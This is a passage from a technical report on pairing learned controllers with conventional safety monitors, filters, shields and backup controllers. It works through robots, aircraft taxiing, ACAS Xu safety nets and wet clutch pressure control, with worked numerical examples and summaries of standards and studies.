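where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it therefore stays above h₀e^(−γt) or equal to it, which is never negative. Unlike the Lyapunov functions in the previous section, h doesn't have to draw the system towards a particular point, so the learned component can move freely within the safe set.

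Let the state x change at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, and let u_L be the learned component's command. In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_L|² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

The left side of the condition is dh/dt, calculated from the model. Since dh/dt is linear in u, the problem of choosing u is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve quickly.

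For the robot and the wall, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest braking. This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. As the robot approaches, d falls at a rate of v, and v changes at a rate of u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

If v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s², γ = 1/s and d = 15 metres, then h is 5 metres and the limit is 5 × (5/10 − 1) = −2.5 m/s². If the network requests +1 m/s², the filter brakes the robot at half strength instead. At 30 metres, h is 20 metres and the limit is +5 m/s², so the request passes. The filter starts to alter that request at 22 metres and applies full braking at 10 metres.

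A larger γ lets the robot approach faster and brake later. With γ = 2/s, the limit at 15 metres is zero, so the robot may keep its speed. A smaller γ makes braking gentler, but the filter rejects more commands from which the robot could still have stopped.

The choice of h matters more. Full braking satisfies the condition above as long as h isn't negative, so the filter can always find a permitted command. If an engineer used h = d instead, dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't depend on u. At 8 metres and 10 m/s, no command could satisfy the condition. This h is positive everywhere in front of the wall, but it leaves out the distance the robot needs to brake.

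The condition also relies on the command changing continuously. If the filter runs every 0.5 seconds and holds the command at −2.5 m/s² in between, h falls from 5 metres to 2.66, below the formula's lower bound of 3.03. The robot is still safe here, but a filter with a long interval needs an extra margin, as a slow monitor does.

A more common complaint is that a filter worsens the system's performance. Chen, Hereid and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing the performance of a safe controller via supervised learning*, cite an adaptive cruise control in which the filter caused spikes in the command. In another system, the controller did not account for obstacles, so the filter had to intervene often and severely. To keep an articulated truck in its lane, they trained a network on trajectories that already satisfied the barrier condition. In a simulation with 312 state variables, the filter then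 rarely had to intervene, although they had designed it using a model with only eight.

### Shields for discrete actions

Some learned components choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, for which "the nearest permitted command" has little meaning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield for such cases from safety rules, written in a formal logic, and a simplified model with a finite number of states. Typical rules are that a tank must never hold less than 1 litre, or that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after opening.

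The computation treats safety as a game between the system, which chooses the actions, and the environment, which chooses everything else. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. An algorithm finds all states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. These states are the discrete counterpart of the recoverable set, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in them.

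Suppose a tank holds 10 litres and a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The open valve adds two litres per second, and people draw either one litre or nothing each second. If the valve opens at 5 litres and nobody draws water, the level rises to 7, 9 and then 11 litres before the valve may close. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow this. The shield lets the valve open only at 4 litres or less, and forces it to open at 1 litre, because drawing another litre would empty the tank and break the rule. From 2 to 4 litres, the network is free to choose. No shield exists for a tank that holds only 6 litres, because the valve would have to open by the time the level reached 1 litre, and the level could then rise to 7.

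A shield can give the learned component a list of safe actions before each choice, or check each choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, the rules hold from the start of training, as long as the shield's model covers everything the environment can do. If the model leaves out the fact that people sometimes draw two litres in a second, the shield for the 10-litre tank may leave the valve closed at 2 litres and let the tank run dry.

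In experiments on several tasks, Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones. They say the main drawback is that shielding needs an approximate model. That model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules, which keeps the computation manageable, but the number of states still multiplies with every quantity it includes.

### Predictive safety filters

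A predictive safety filter doesn't need a complete safe set in advance. In every cycle it looks for a plan that begins as close as possible to the learned command and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate this as an optimisation over the next N commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}:

minimise |u₀ − u_L| subject to

- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), so the predicted states follow the model.
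- Every predicted state and command stays within its limits.
- The last state, x_N, lies in a small set where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The filter sends u₀ to the motors and repeats the calculation in the next cycle. If it finds no new plan, it can follow the remaining N − 1 steps of the previous one. Black-Box Simplex also stores plans, but its monitor rejects an unsafe command, while the filter searches for the closest safe alternative.

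In the robot example, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the final set consists of standing still in front of the wall. When the robot is 11 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it can keep its speed for one more step, because it will then have exactly the 10 metres it needs to stop. The filter therefore changes a request of +1 m/s² to zero, and one step later it brakes at full strength. The table compares this filter with the barrier function above and with fixed limits of −5 and +2 m/s², for a robot moving at 10 m/s whose network requests +1 m/s².

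| Distance to the wall | Fixed limits | Barrier function (γ = 1/s) | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 15 m | +1 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 11 m | +1 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 10 m | +1 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The predictive filter intervenes later than the barrier function, but a vehicle's passengers might prefer the barrier function. The predictive filter also needs much more computing power, because it has to plan far enough ahead to stop. Stopping from 10 m/s takes two seconds, or 20 steps, so a filter that planned only ten steps ahead would find no safe plan at this speed, even in an empty hall.

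When the model is uncertain, the real path may differ from the predicted one, usually by more with each step. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a widening tube that should contain the real path with a chosen probability. They then tighten the limits on the predicted path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing up without overshooting the top. The initial data covered only the region around the hanging position, so the filter had to let the pendulum into unfamiliar states gradually, while a way back still existed.

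### When the model or the barrier function is wrong

Every guarantee about the state holds for the model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot's brakes manage only 4 m/s² instead of 5. When the robot is 11 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, the barrier function gives h = 1 metre, so the robot counts as safe. But it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

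A robust filter uses the worst case that its designers consider possible. If they set b to 4 m/s², the limit at 15 metres becomes −3 m/s² instead of −2.5, and the filter allows the request for +1 m/s² only at 25 metres or more, instead of 22. The extra margin is modest for one uncertain quantity, but the margins add up when mass, friction, wind and sensor errors are also uncertain.

Chen and colleagues required that for every state in the truck's safe set and every disturbance in a given range, some permitted steering command satisfies the barrier condition. The command may depend on the curvature of the road, which the truck can measure, but it has to work for any side wind in the range, and the guarantee does not cover stronger gusts. *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (2018) instead estimates the model while the robot is moving,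 for robots whose behaviour changes over time, so the guarantee holds only once the estimate is accurate.

A filter also needs a way to respond when the system has already left the safe set. The barrier condition helps by requiring h to rise when h is negative, but the system can't always meet that requirement. At 9 metres and 10 m/s, the robot would have to brake at 5.5 m/s², which its brakes can't do. In a predictive filter, the optimisation may have no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and they prove that it leads the system back to states from which the original filter works.

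No safety margin protects against a hazard that the barrier function h leaves out. If h includes only the distance to the wall, it permits the robot to run over a cable on the floor, even when every calculation is correct.

### Learned barrier functions

Finding h is easy for one robot and one wall, but hard for machines with many interacting parts. For the truck, Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a polynomial h. The algorithm alternated between improving the controller and improving the barrier function, holding the other fixed each time. This method produces a proof along with the function, but it requires a polynomial model, and the search becomes computationally demanding as the number of variables grows.

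Another option is to learn the function from data. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) trained a network to act as a Lyapunov function for two joints of a robot arm, using 99 samples. Measurement noise can undermine the resulting stability proof, so the method relaxes the condition by a small margin and guarantees safety only with a certain probability.

Such a network is a neural certificate, a learned function that would prove the system safe if it met the required conditions in every relevant state. Because the certificate is learned, it needs verification too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* shows how quickly verification becomes harder as the network grows. Its test case is a satellite that must approach another within a safe corridor, with six state variables for position and speed. Verifying a barrier function with two layers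 of eight units took 50 seconds, and verifying one with four such layers took about four minutes. With eight layers of 16 units, the verifier had found no answer after two hours.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu therefore verify the certificate while the satellite is flying, and only for states it could soon reach. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions, and its output is a linear function of the state within each one. The barrier condition then reduces to a set of linear inequalities that can be checked quickly. The monitor first calculates which states the satellite could reach. If some of them are unsafe, it finds the boundary where h is zero and checks the regions along it. This requires the range of the learned controller's commands, but no information about how that controller works. Checking up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the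 satellite receives a new command every 100 milliseconds.

For the certificate that the static verifier could not verify, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated flights when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A flawed certificate can therefore still be valid for all the states the satellite will encounter in the next few seconds. Checking further ahead gives earlier warnings but also covers more states that the satellite will never reach, so more of the warnings may be false alarms.

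When the monitor finds a violation, it triggers a fail-safe response instead of correcting the command, so the satellite still needs a backup controller. The prediction also depends on a linear approximation of the orbital motion. Near the boundary of the certified region, the monitor has more regions to check and less time to check them, and the fail-safe response may come too late.

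## Which conditions must hold before such a pairing can be relied on?

Engineers can rely on a pairing if the conventional component can recognise every dangerous situation, has a safe response to each and has time to carry it out. The learned component must also stay in control often enough to be worth installing. An international technical report turns some of these requirements into a rule for choosing a design, based on six conditions that engineers can test.

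### Three patterns in ISO/IEC TR 5469

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) concerns functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it.

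Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented the draft's rule for choosing between three patterns:

- Switching: if engineers can build a safe backup without AI, the system detects unsafe conditions and switches to it. The backup may perform less well, and may consist of doing nothing.
- Supervision: if engineers can determine a safe subset of actions, in advance or during operation, a supervisor keeps the learned component within that subset.
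- Redundancy: if neither is possible, several learned components run side by side. A voter or aggregator combines their outputs, and the design includes a safety reserve.

The published report covers the same three patterns in the same order, then has a section on statistical evaluation. Simplex is a switching design, while safety filters and shields are forms of supervision.

Redundancy is the fallback because the system still depends on components that nobody can fully verify. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend that different teams build the redundant components, using different training data, labelling rules and hardware, to make shared faults less likely.

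*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) analysed such a design for driverless freight trains, which must recognise obstacles on open track. Three two-channel detection units examine the scene, and a voter accepts a result only if all three agree. Otherwise, the system defaults to its safe reaction.

Unanimous voting reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. Suppose each unit overlooks one obstacle in 1,000. If the units fail independently, all three overlook the same obstacle only once in a billion. But if each unit reports a non-existent obstacle in one scene out of 100, the train reacts needlessly in about three scenes out of 100.

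Peleska and colleagues estimate that their design would have fewer than one hazardous failure per 10 million hours, again assuming independence. The estimate applies only up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains. The design uses AI only for perception, so engineers can certify most of the train's control system under existing railway standards. Voting replaces only the monitor, so the train still needs a safe reaction.

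ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, under the same title as TR 5469. The *New Work Item Proposal* for the specification's guidance part again includes conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, and covers how security threats can affect safety. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

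### Six conditions and their tests

A monitor can detect danger only if there is something it can measure and check. The backup controller needs a safe action and enough time to take it. A supervisor needs the same information as the monitor to work out which actions are safe, and at least one safe action must remain in every state the system may enter. The last condition is that the pairing must be useful, because the other conditions could all hold even if the learned component were almost never in control.

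| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Engineers can state the hazard in measurable quantities | Write each hazard as a limit on named quantities, then see whether the limits would have flagged known accidents and near misses |
| Trusted sensors can measure these quantities | Compare the largest sensor error with the gap between normal operation and the limit |
| Checking is simpler than solving | Try to verify the monitor and the backup controller completely by established methods |
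| A safe action exists from every permitted state | Calculate the recoverable set and forbid all states outside it |
| There is time to take the safe action | Add up the worst delays in sensing, computing, switching and acting, and compare the total with the time until harm occurs |
| Interventions are rare enough to keep the benefit | Count interventions during normal operation and compare the pairing with the conventional component alone |

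For example, suppose a learned controller sets the heater power in an industrial fryer, and the oil must never reach 200 °C. This limit applies to one quantity, so the monitor can check it with a single comparison. The thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C. The safe action is to switch off the heater, after which the hot element can still warm the oil by 5 °C. The monitor checks every ten seconds, and the heater can raise the temperature by 0.3 °C per second, or 3 °C between checks. The monitor must therefore switch off the heater at a reading of 200 − 2 − 5 − 3 = 190 °C.

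If the fryer normally runs at 180 °C and varies by 3 °C, the monitor almost never intervenes. If a recipe needs 192 °C, the fryer is still safe, but the monitor keeps switching off the heater, which makes the learned controller useless. Checking every second would raise the threshold to 192.7 °C, which is still too close to 192 °C when the temperature varies by 3 °C. A better thermometer could raise it by at most another 2 °C, so this recipe probably needs a heater that stores less heat.

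Undercooked chicken is also a hazard, but the oil temperature does not reveal it. Engineers can specify a minimum temperature for the centre of each piece, yet the fryer has no sensor there. They could train a network to judge from a camera image whether the chicken is done, but that monitor would be as hard to verify as the controller it checks.

Switching off the heater would not be enough in a chemical reactor whose contents produce their own heat. Its recoverable set ends at the temperature where the reaction starts producing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, even if the vessel could withstand much higher temperatures.

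Another controller can also make a safe action unavailable. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* describes this problem in telecommunications networks, where one controller may reduce the available resources to save energy while another is trying to increase throughput. The assumptions behind a decision can then stop being true after a monitor has approved it. The test for a safe action therefore has to include everything other controllers could do in the meantime.

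How rare interventions need to be depends on how much disruption each one causes. A monitor that checks ten times per second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 intervenes needlessly 3.6 times per hour on average. That rate is acceptable for a fryer but not for a car that brakes hard each time. The benefit that remains can be measured by comparing the pairing with each controller alone. In the drone experiment by Desai and colleagues, the untrusted controller was 14 seconds faster than the backup controller, and the pairing kept ten of those seconds.

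### What ASTM F3269 requires in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this kind of pairing run-time assurance. ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. The standard was written for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped write the draft of the standard's second edition, and they describe it in the paper *ASTM F3269*.

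The draft requires the monitor, the switch and the backup controller to meet the same level of assurance as the function they protect. A monitor developed to a lower level is not enough for an aircraft safety function that needs the highest. The backup controller must work safely over the complex function's whole operating range. The monitor must not use data from an unverified source directly. An input manager, which engineers must also verify, first checks that the data are valid and consistent.

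The central requirement is that, at every point in the complex function's intended operating range, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup controller can keep the aircraft safe. Designers describe this range by, for example, speed or sensor range. Where either the monitor or the backup is missing, they must develop one or forbid operation there.

Suppose a learned controller can fly a winged drone at up to 30 m/s. The monitor is reliable only up to 25 m/s, and the backup controller needs at least 10 m/s to keep the drone in the air. The drone may use the learned controller only between 10 and 25 m/s, unless engineers improve the monitor or add another backup controller for slow flight.

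Designers also have to choose a suitable switching threshold, allow for delays and prevent rapid switching. If several monitors recommend different responses, the system must have an order of priority so that the switch receives a single instruction. The draft leaves the method to the designer.

One of its examples is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center. The monitor compares the drone's position with a permitted area and ends the flight if the drone leaves it, which keeps the drone from flying over a populated area. In another, the complex function is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed up first by a conventional controller and then by the human pilot. The second edition is meant to let manufacturers update the complex function after certification with as little recertification as possible, which would be a major advantage for learned components that engineers retrain.

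### A neural network for taxiing

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) demonstrates run-time assurance for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal identifies the underlying software as Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer (2020) describes the design in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. His team at Collins Aerospace based it on the first edition of F3269.

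The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and this estimate guides the steering. The main hazard is leaving the runway or taxiway, which engineers can express as a limit on the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimate that distance independently of the network:

- The GPS monitor calculates it from the aircraft's velocity.
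- The vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns in an image.
- The inertial monitor calculates it from measured accelerations.

A selector uses the monitor with the most reliable current estimate. This is normally the GPS monitor, but the selector switches to the vision monitor if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. The vision monitor also corrects the GPS monitor's position estimate. The inertial monitor is a last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration puts its position estimate off by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

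A contingency manager then chooses whether the aircraft continues normally, slows down or halts, based on where it is and where it would come to a stop. For example, an aircraft that is moving at 10 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways. At 5 m/s, it needs 6.25 metres and drifts only half a metre. Slowing down therefore leaves more room and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft needs to halt less often. Fewer halts matter because an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in another aircraft's way, even though it can't leave the pavement.

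Cofer asks whether monitors and backups can be simpler to verify than the network. In this case they probably can be, because their task is easier. The network has to locate the centreline accurately enough for smooth steering, whereas the monitor only has to check that the aircraft is still on a strip of pavement many metres wide. Cofer's team also generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

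To test the design, the team used poorly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. This is good evidence that the monitors can handle a severe defect, but weaker evidence about how often they would unnecessarily interrupt a well-trained network.

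The team next applied the approach to airborne collision avoidance, where the aircraft cannot stop. Cofer (2023) reports that they also analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network itself, using Marabou, a neural network verifier. The network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but did not turn it away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Formal analysis therefore found a fault before flight that a monitor would otherwise have had to catch in the air.

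### ACAS Xu and its safety net

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally used lookup tables to choose the best advisory for each situation from five options: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while 45 neural networks that approximate them need about 3 megabytes.

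But approximation introduces errors. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work cannot prove that the networks are free of faults. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reported that the networks replacing the tables in an early version were unsafe.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping part of the tables. Their design, called a safety net, works in three steps:

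1. Before deployment, engineers divide all possible situations into boxes, each covering a small range of every input.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the network's advice agrees with the table throughout each box. If it can't, the system keeps the table's entries for that box.
3. In flight, a simple program checks whether the current situation is in a stored box. If so, it uses the table, and otherwise the network.

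A fast verifier based on bounds checked the boxes first, and slower solvers handled those it left undecided. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The study fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only one value for the time until their closest approach, which left 304,000 boxes. One set of networks took up about 122 megabytes and agreed with the tables in 95.4% of cases, and its safety net took up 162 kilobytes. Another set took up about 218 megabytes and agreed in 95.8% of cases, with a safety net of 39 kilobytes.

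The hazard here is advice that differs from the table's, so engineers can search for every dangerous input before flight. The monitor only has to look up the current situation in a list, which is far simpler than choosing an advisory. A safe action is always available because the table supplies one. But the safety net can guarantee only that the system gives the same advice as the table, including any mistakes, and no advice can prevent a collision once two aircraft are too close to manoeuvre.

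*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later organised the safety argument for ACAS Xu around a future aviation standard for machine learning. Christensen and colleagues then built safety nets for two simplified, publicly available systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X. One gives horizontal advice and the other vertical. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong, rather than proving agreement over boxes.

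| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The networks get about 7,500 points wrong in the horizontal system and about 810,000 in the vertical one. Corrections therefore take up over 99% of the vertical system's memory, although the networks are right almost 98% of the time. With a worse network, the system would need more corrections but would give the same advice at every point, so having fewer corrections saves memory here but doesn't improve performance. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Both systems are also fast enough, since a decision takes less than a tenth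 of a millisecond on a workstation and ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

The weakness is that the guarantee covers only what happens after the system rounds each real situation to the nearest point in a table. The horizontal tables contain 41 bearings to the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, this shifts the other aircraft's assumed position sideways by almost 1,600 feet, more than three times the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. The boxes of Damour and colleagues avoid this problem because the proof covers every value inside them.

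The newer systems are also much smaller than the real ones. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering ACAS Xu's full operating range would require about 1.2 billion points, compared with the 53,792 that each horizontal network now covers. They therefore present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of a certified system.

Engineers may also be able to do without the networks, and so without a safeguard for them, if they can compress the lookup tables enough to fit on an aircraft's computer. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the tables with a conventional data structure that represents decisions as a branching graph.

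### When the network's internals matter

Engineers can monitor a network's outputs and their effects, or its internal activity. Cofer lists examples of both. A monitor can check whether an output exceeds a limit or whether an aircraft is still on the runway. It can also look for patterns of activity inside the network that engineers have linked to poor performance.

If the first five conditions hold, the conventional component doesn't need information about the network's internals. The taxiing monitors measure the aircraft's position in the same way whether the steering comes from a network, a person or a faulty cable. Cofer's design also includes a monitor that estimates whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, but uses it only to help the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. If that monitor overestimates the resemblance, the position monitors can intervene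 again.

Analysing the inside of a network can provide stronger evidence before deployment than testing its outputs. Christensen and colleagues only compared their networks' answers with the table, which they could do for every point because the list was finite. A box also contains infinitely many situations between the points, which can't all be tested, so proving that a network gives the right advice throughout the box requires a verifier that analyses the network's weights.

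The learned component's internals also become important when the conventional component has no trusted way to measure the hazard. In *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Bacciu, Carta and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses between a relaxed and a sporty driving style to reduce its passenger's stress. If sport mode is forbidden in certain areas, the network's internals don't matter for enforcing that restriction, because a simple rule can block sport mode there using only the car's location.

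But sport mode may also require a passenger who is calm enough to take over in an emergency. The car uses another network to predict stress from measurements such as heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. No conventional sensor measures stress directly, so a rule that blocks sport mode for stressed passengers is only as reliable as the prediction. Bacciu and colleagues therefore propose calculating how far the prediction could change if the measurements were slightly wrong, and restricting the car to safe driving styles when the uncertainty is too great. The calculation uses a reference set of recorded measurements, which they emphasize must cover as many driving conditions as possible.

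## Why does clutch pressure control suit the approach?

Clutch pressure control suits the approach because a conventional controller can already do the job acceptably, so a learned component only has to make small corrections. The main hazards depend on pressure, slip and temperature, which a car can measure or estimate and a simple program can check. The approach is harder to apply to gearboxes with two clutches, and limiting pressure alone doesn't prevent every harmful engagement.

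### How a wet clutch engages

A clutch connects two rotating shafts, such as those of an engine and a gearbox, and lets them turn at different speeds while it is open. A wet clutch contains a stack of thin, ring-shaped plates running in oil. Friction plates turn with one shaft, and the steel plates between them turn with the other. Oil pressure moves a piston that presses the stack together, and an electrically operated valve, the solenoid, sets that pressure. The gearbox computer controls the clutch through the current it sends to this valve.

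Engagement has four phases:

1. Filling: oil flows in behind the piston, which moves towards the plates against a spring. The clutch transmits almost no torque (turning force) yet.
2. First contact: the piston reaches the stack and squeezes the oil film between the plates. The pressure at which this happens is the touch point.
3. Slip: the plates rub against each other at different speeds, and friction brings the speeds together.
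4. Lock-up: both shafts turn at the same speed, and the computer raises the pressure to keep the plates from slipping again.

Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Process Regression for In-vehicle Disconnect Clutch Transfer Function Development*, explain that the oil film carries all the torque at first, then shares it with the plates as they touch, and after lock-up the plates alone carry it.

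During slip, the torque is approximately

T = μ · p · A · N · r,

where μ is the coefficient of friction, p the effective pressure (the pressure above the touch point), A the area it acts on, N the number of friction surfaces and r their average radius. With μ = 0.12, A = 0.01 m², N = 8 and r = 0.07 m, an effective pressure of 5 bar, or 500,000 pascals, gives 336 newton-metres (Nm). Each bar contributes 67.2 Nm. After lock-up, the formula gives the most the clutch can carry before it slips again.

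If the pressure is too low, the plates slip for too long, overheat and wear. If it is so low that the clutch can't carry the engine's torque, the engine races while the car barely accelerates. If the pressure is too high, the speeds match abruptly and the passengers feel a jolt. If the pressure arrives too early, the new gear can engage before the old one has released, and the two gears then work against each other.

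Engineers can't avoid these problems by eliminating slip. Park and Choi point out in *Adaptive slip engagement control of a wet clutch in vehicle powertrain* that a gearbox clutch has to slip at every gear change. In their hybrid car, the clutch between the engine and the electric motor also has to slip when the car starts on a steep hill.

### Why the right pressure keeps changing

To produce a given torque, the computer relies on two relations, one between current and pressure and one between pressure and torque. Park and Choi explain why neither stays fixed. The same current gives a different pressure depending on whether the current has been rising or falling (hysteresis), and the size of this difference varies with oil temperature. The relation between pressure and torque changes because wear moves the touch point and temperature changes the friction. Production cars have no clutch torque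 sensor, because it would cost too much and take up too much space, so the computer can't measure the error directly.

In the example above, wear that raises the touch point by 0.3 bar reduces the torque by 20 Nm. If μ rises from 0.12 to 0.14, the torque at 5 bar increases from 336 to 392 Nm.

Bagla and Schneider (2020), in *Fast Data-Driven Modeling of Hydraulic Clutch Control Pressure with Latch-State Classification*, studied the hydraulic circuit for one clutch in a five-speed automatic gearbox. The circuit has hysteresis, partly because the friction on a sliding valve reverses when the valve changes direction. Delays between the current and the pressure add to the hysteresis, so it also depends on how fast the current changes. When the solenoid's output pressure passes a threshold, a latch valve raises the clutch pressure to the full supply pressure of about 17.7 bar, a jump that a single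 smooth curve can't represent.

Calibrating all this by hand takes many experiments. *Inverse Parametric Uncertain Identification using Polynomial Chaos and high-order Moment Matching* (2019) describes a test bench on which a motor drives a gearbox with a wet clutch. The experimenters tried 18 control signals for a single gear change, from neutral to first, at three motor speeds and two loads, which took 108 experiments. Repeating these at three oil temperatures and three stages of wear would take 972 experiments, and a gearbox has many other gear changes. A component that learns from ordinary driving could save much of this work and continue to adjust as the clutch ages.

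### What learning has achieved

In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Tracking Control Exploiting Future Reference Information* (2021), Mayer, Westermann and colleagues trained a clutch controller by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. While the clutch slips, the motor's speed should follow a target curve that engineers designed in advance. The network sets the clutch torque every 10 milliseconds, and its score is based on the squared difference between the actual speed and the target, with zero being perfect. They repeated the training 15 times, each time on 2,000 target curves, and tested the best network from each run on 100 new curves.

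For comparison, they tuned a PI controller, a conventional controller that responds to the present error and the sum of past errors. The scores below are averages. In the test with sudden jumps, the score also included a penalty on the clutch torque, so scores are comparable only within the same column.

| Controller | Smooth targets | Targets with jumps | Smooth targets at various speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
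| PI controller | −0.069 | −1.747 | −0.069 |
| Network given only the current target | −0.303 | −10.936 | −0.377 |
| Network also given the next target, as absolute speeds | −0.035 | −1.597 | −0.102 |
| Network also given the next target, as differences from the present speed | −0.030 | −1.614 | −0.031 |

The best network halved the PI controller's average error on smooth targets. But the network given only the current target did much worse than the PI controller, so the advantage depended on having information about upcoming targets. A conventional controller could use that information too, and Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that real clutch controllers often calculate the motor's torque in advance.

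The PI controller's results also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.534 on smooth targets, compared with 0.020 for the best network. Since no score can be above zero, a spread that large around an average of −0.069 suggests that the PI controller followed most targets closely and a few very badly. Consistency would be a benefit in a car, where a driver may notice one rough gear change among hundreds of smooth ones. However, the simulation left out sensor noise, model errors and limits on the clutch command, all of which affect control of a real gearbox. The network also set the whole torque instead of correcting a conventional command.

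Bagla and Schneider worked with real hardware, but they trained a model of the clutch circuit rather than a controller. They varied the solenoid current between 0 and 1,100 milliamperes on a hydraulic test stand and measured the resulting pressure. Their first model used only the current settings as input and reproduced the general shape of the pressure curve but not its hysteresis. They largely corrected this by adding the current's rate of change as an input, which distinguishes rising current from falling current. The model was still inaccurate near the latch point, so they trained a classifier to separate latched states from the others and fitted separate models to each group.

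The final model followed the measured hysteresis in a held-out recording more closely than a physics simulation did. The simulation was a fairly weak baseline, because its friction settings had been left at their default values. The researchers used an accumulator, a small pressure reservoir, in place of the clutch, and left tests at other temperatures and on other copies of the hardware for later work. Such a model is most useful to engineers who want to test control settings before they change the hardware.

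Shui and colleagues, at Ford, tried several methods of predicting clutch torque from pressure, using 756 test-vehicle measurements from engine restarts. Adding the pressure's rate of change as an input reduced the error on new data by 39% compared with a straight-line fit. Gaussian process regression, a learning method that also estimates its own uncertainty, reduced the remaining error by another 26%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the right input to a simple formula. In the later tests, the reference torque was an estimate from a virtual torque sensor, so the error figures measure agreement with that estimate.

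They also found signs that the clutch's behaviour drifts. Training the model on more than about 2,000 recent data points, or 40 engagements, increased its error because the older data no longer described the clutch. To suit the car's limited computer, they reduced the training set to 200 points, spread evenly over the range of pressures and temperatures. In a test with 124 engagements after a cold start, this cut training time from 65 seconds to 0.03 and raised the error by only 18% compared with using the full data.

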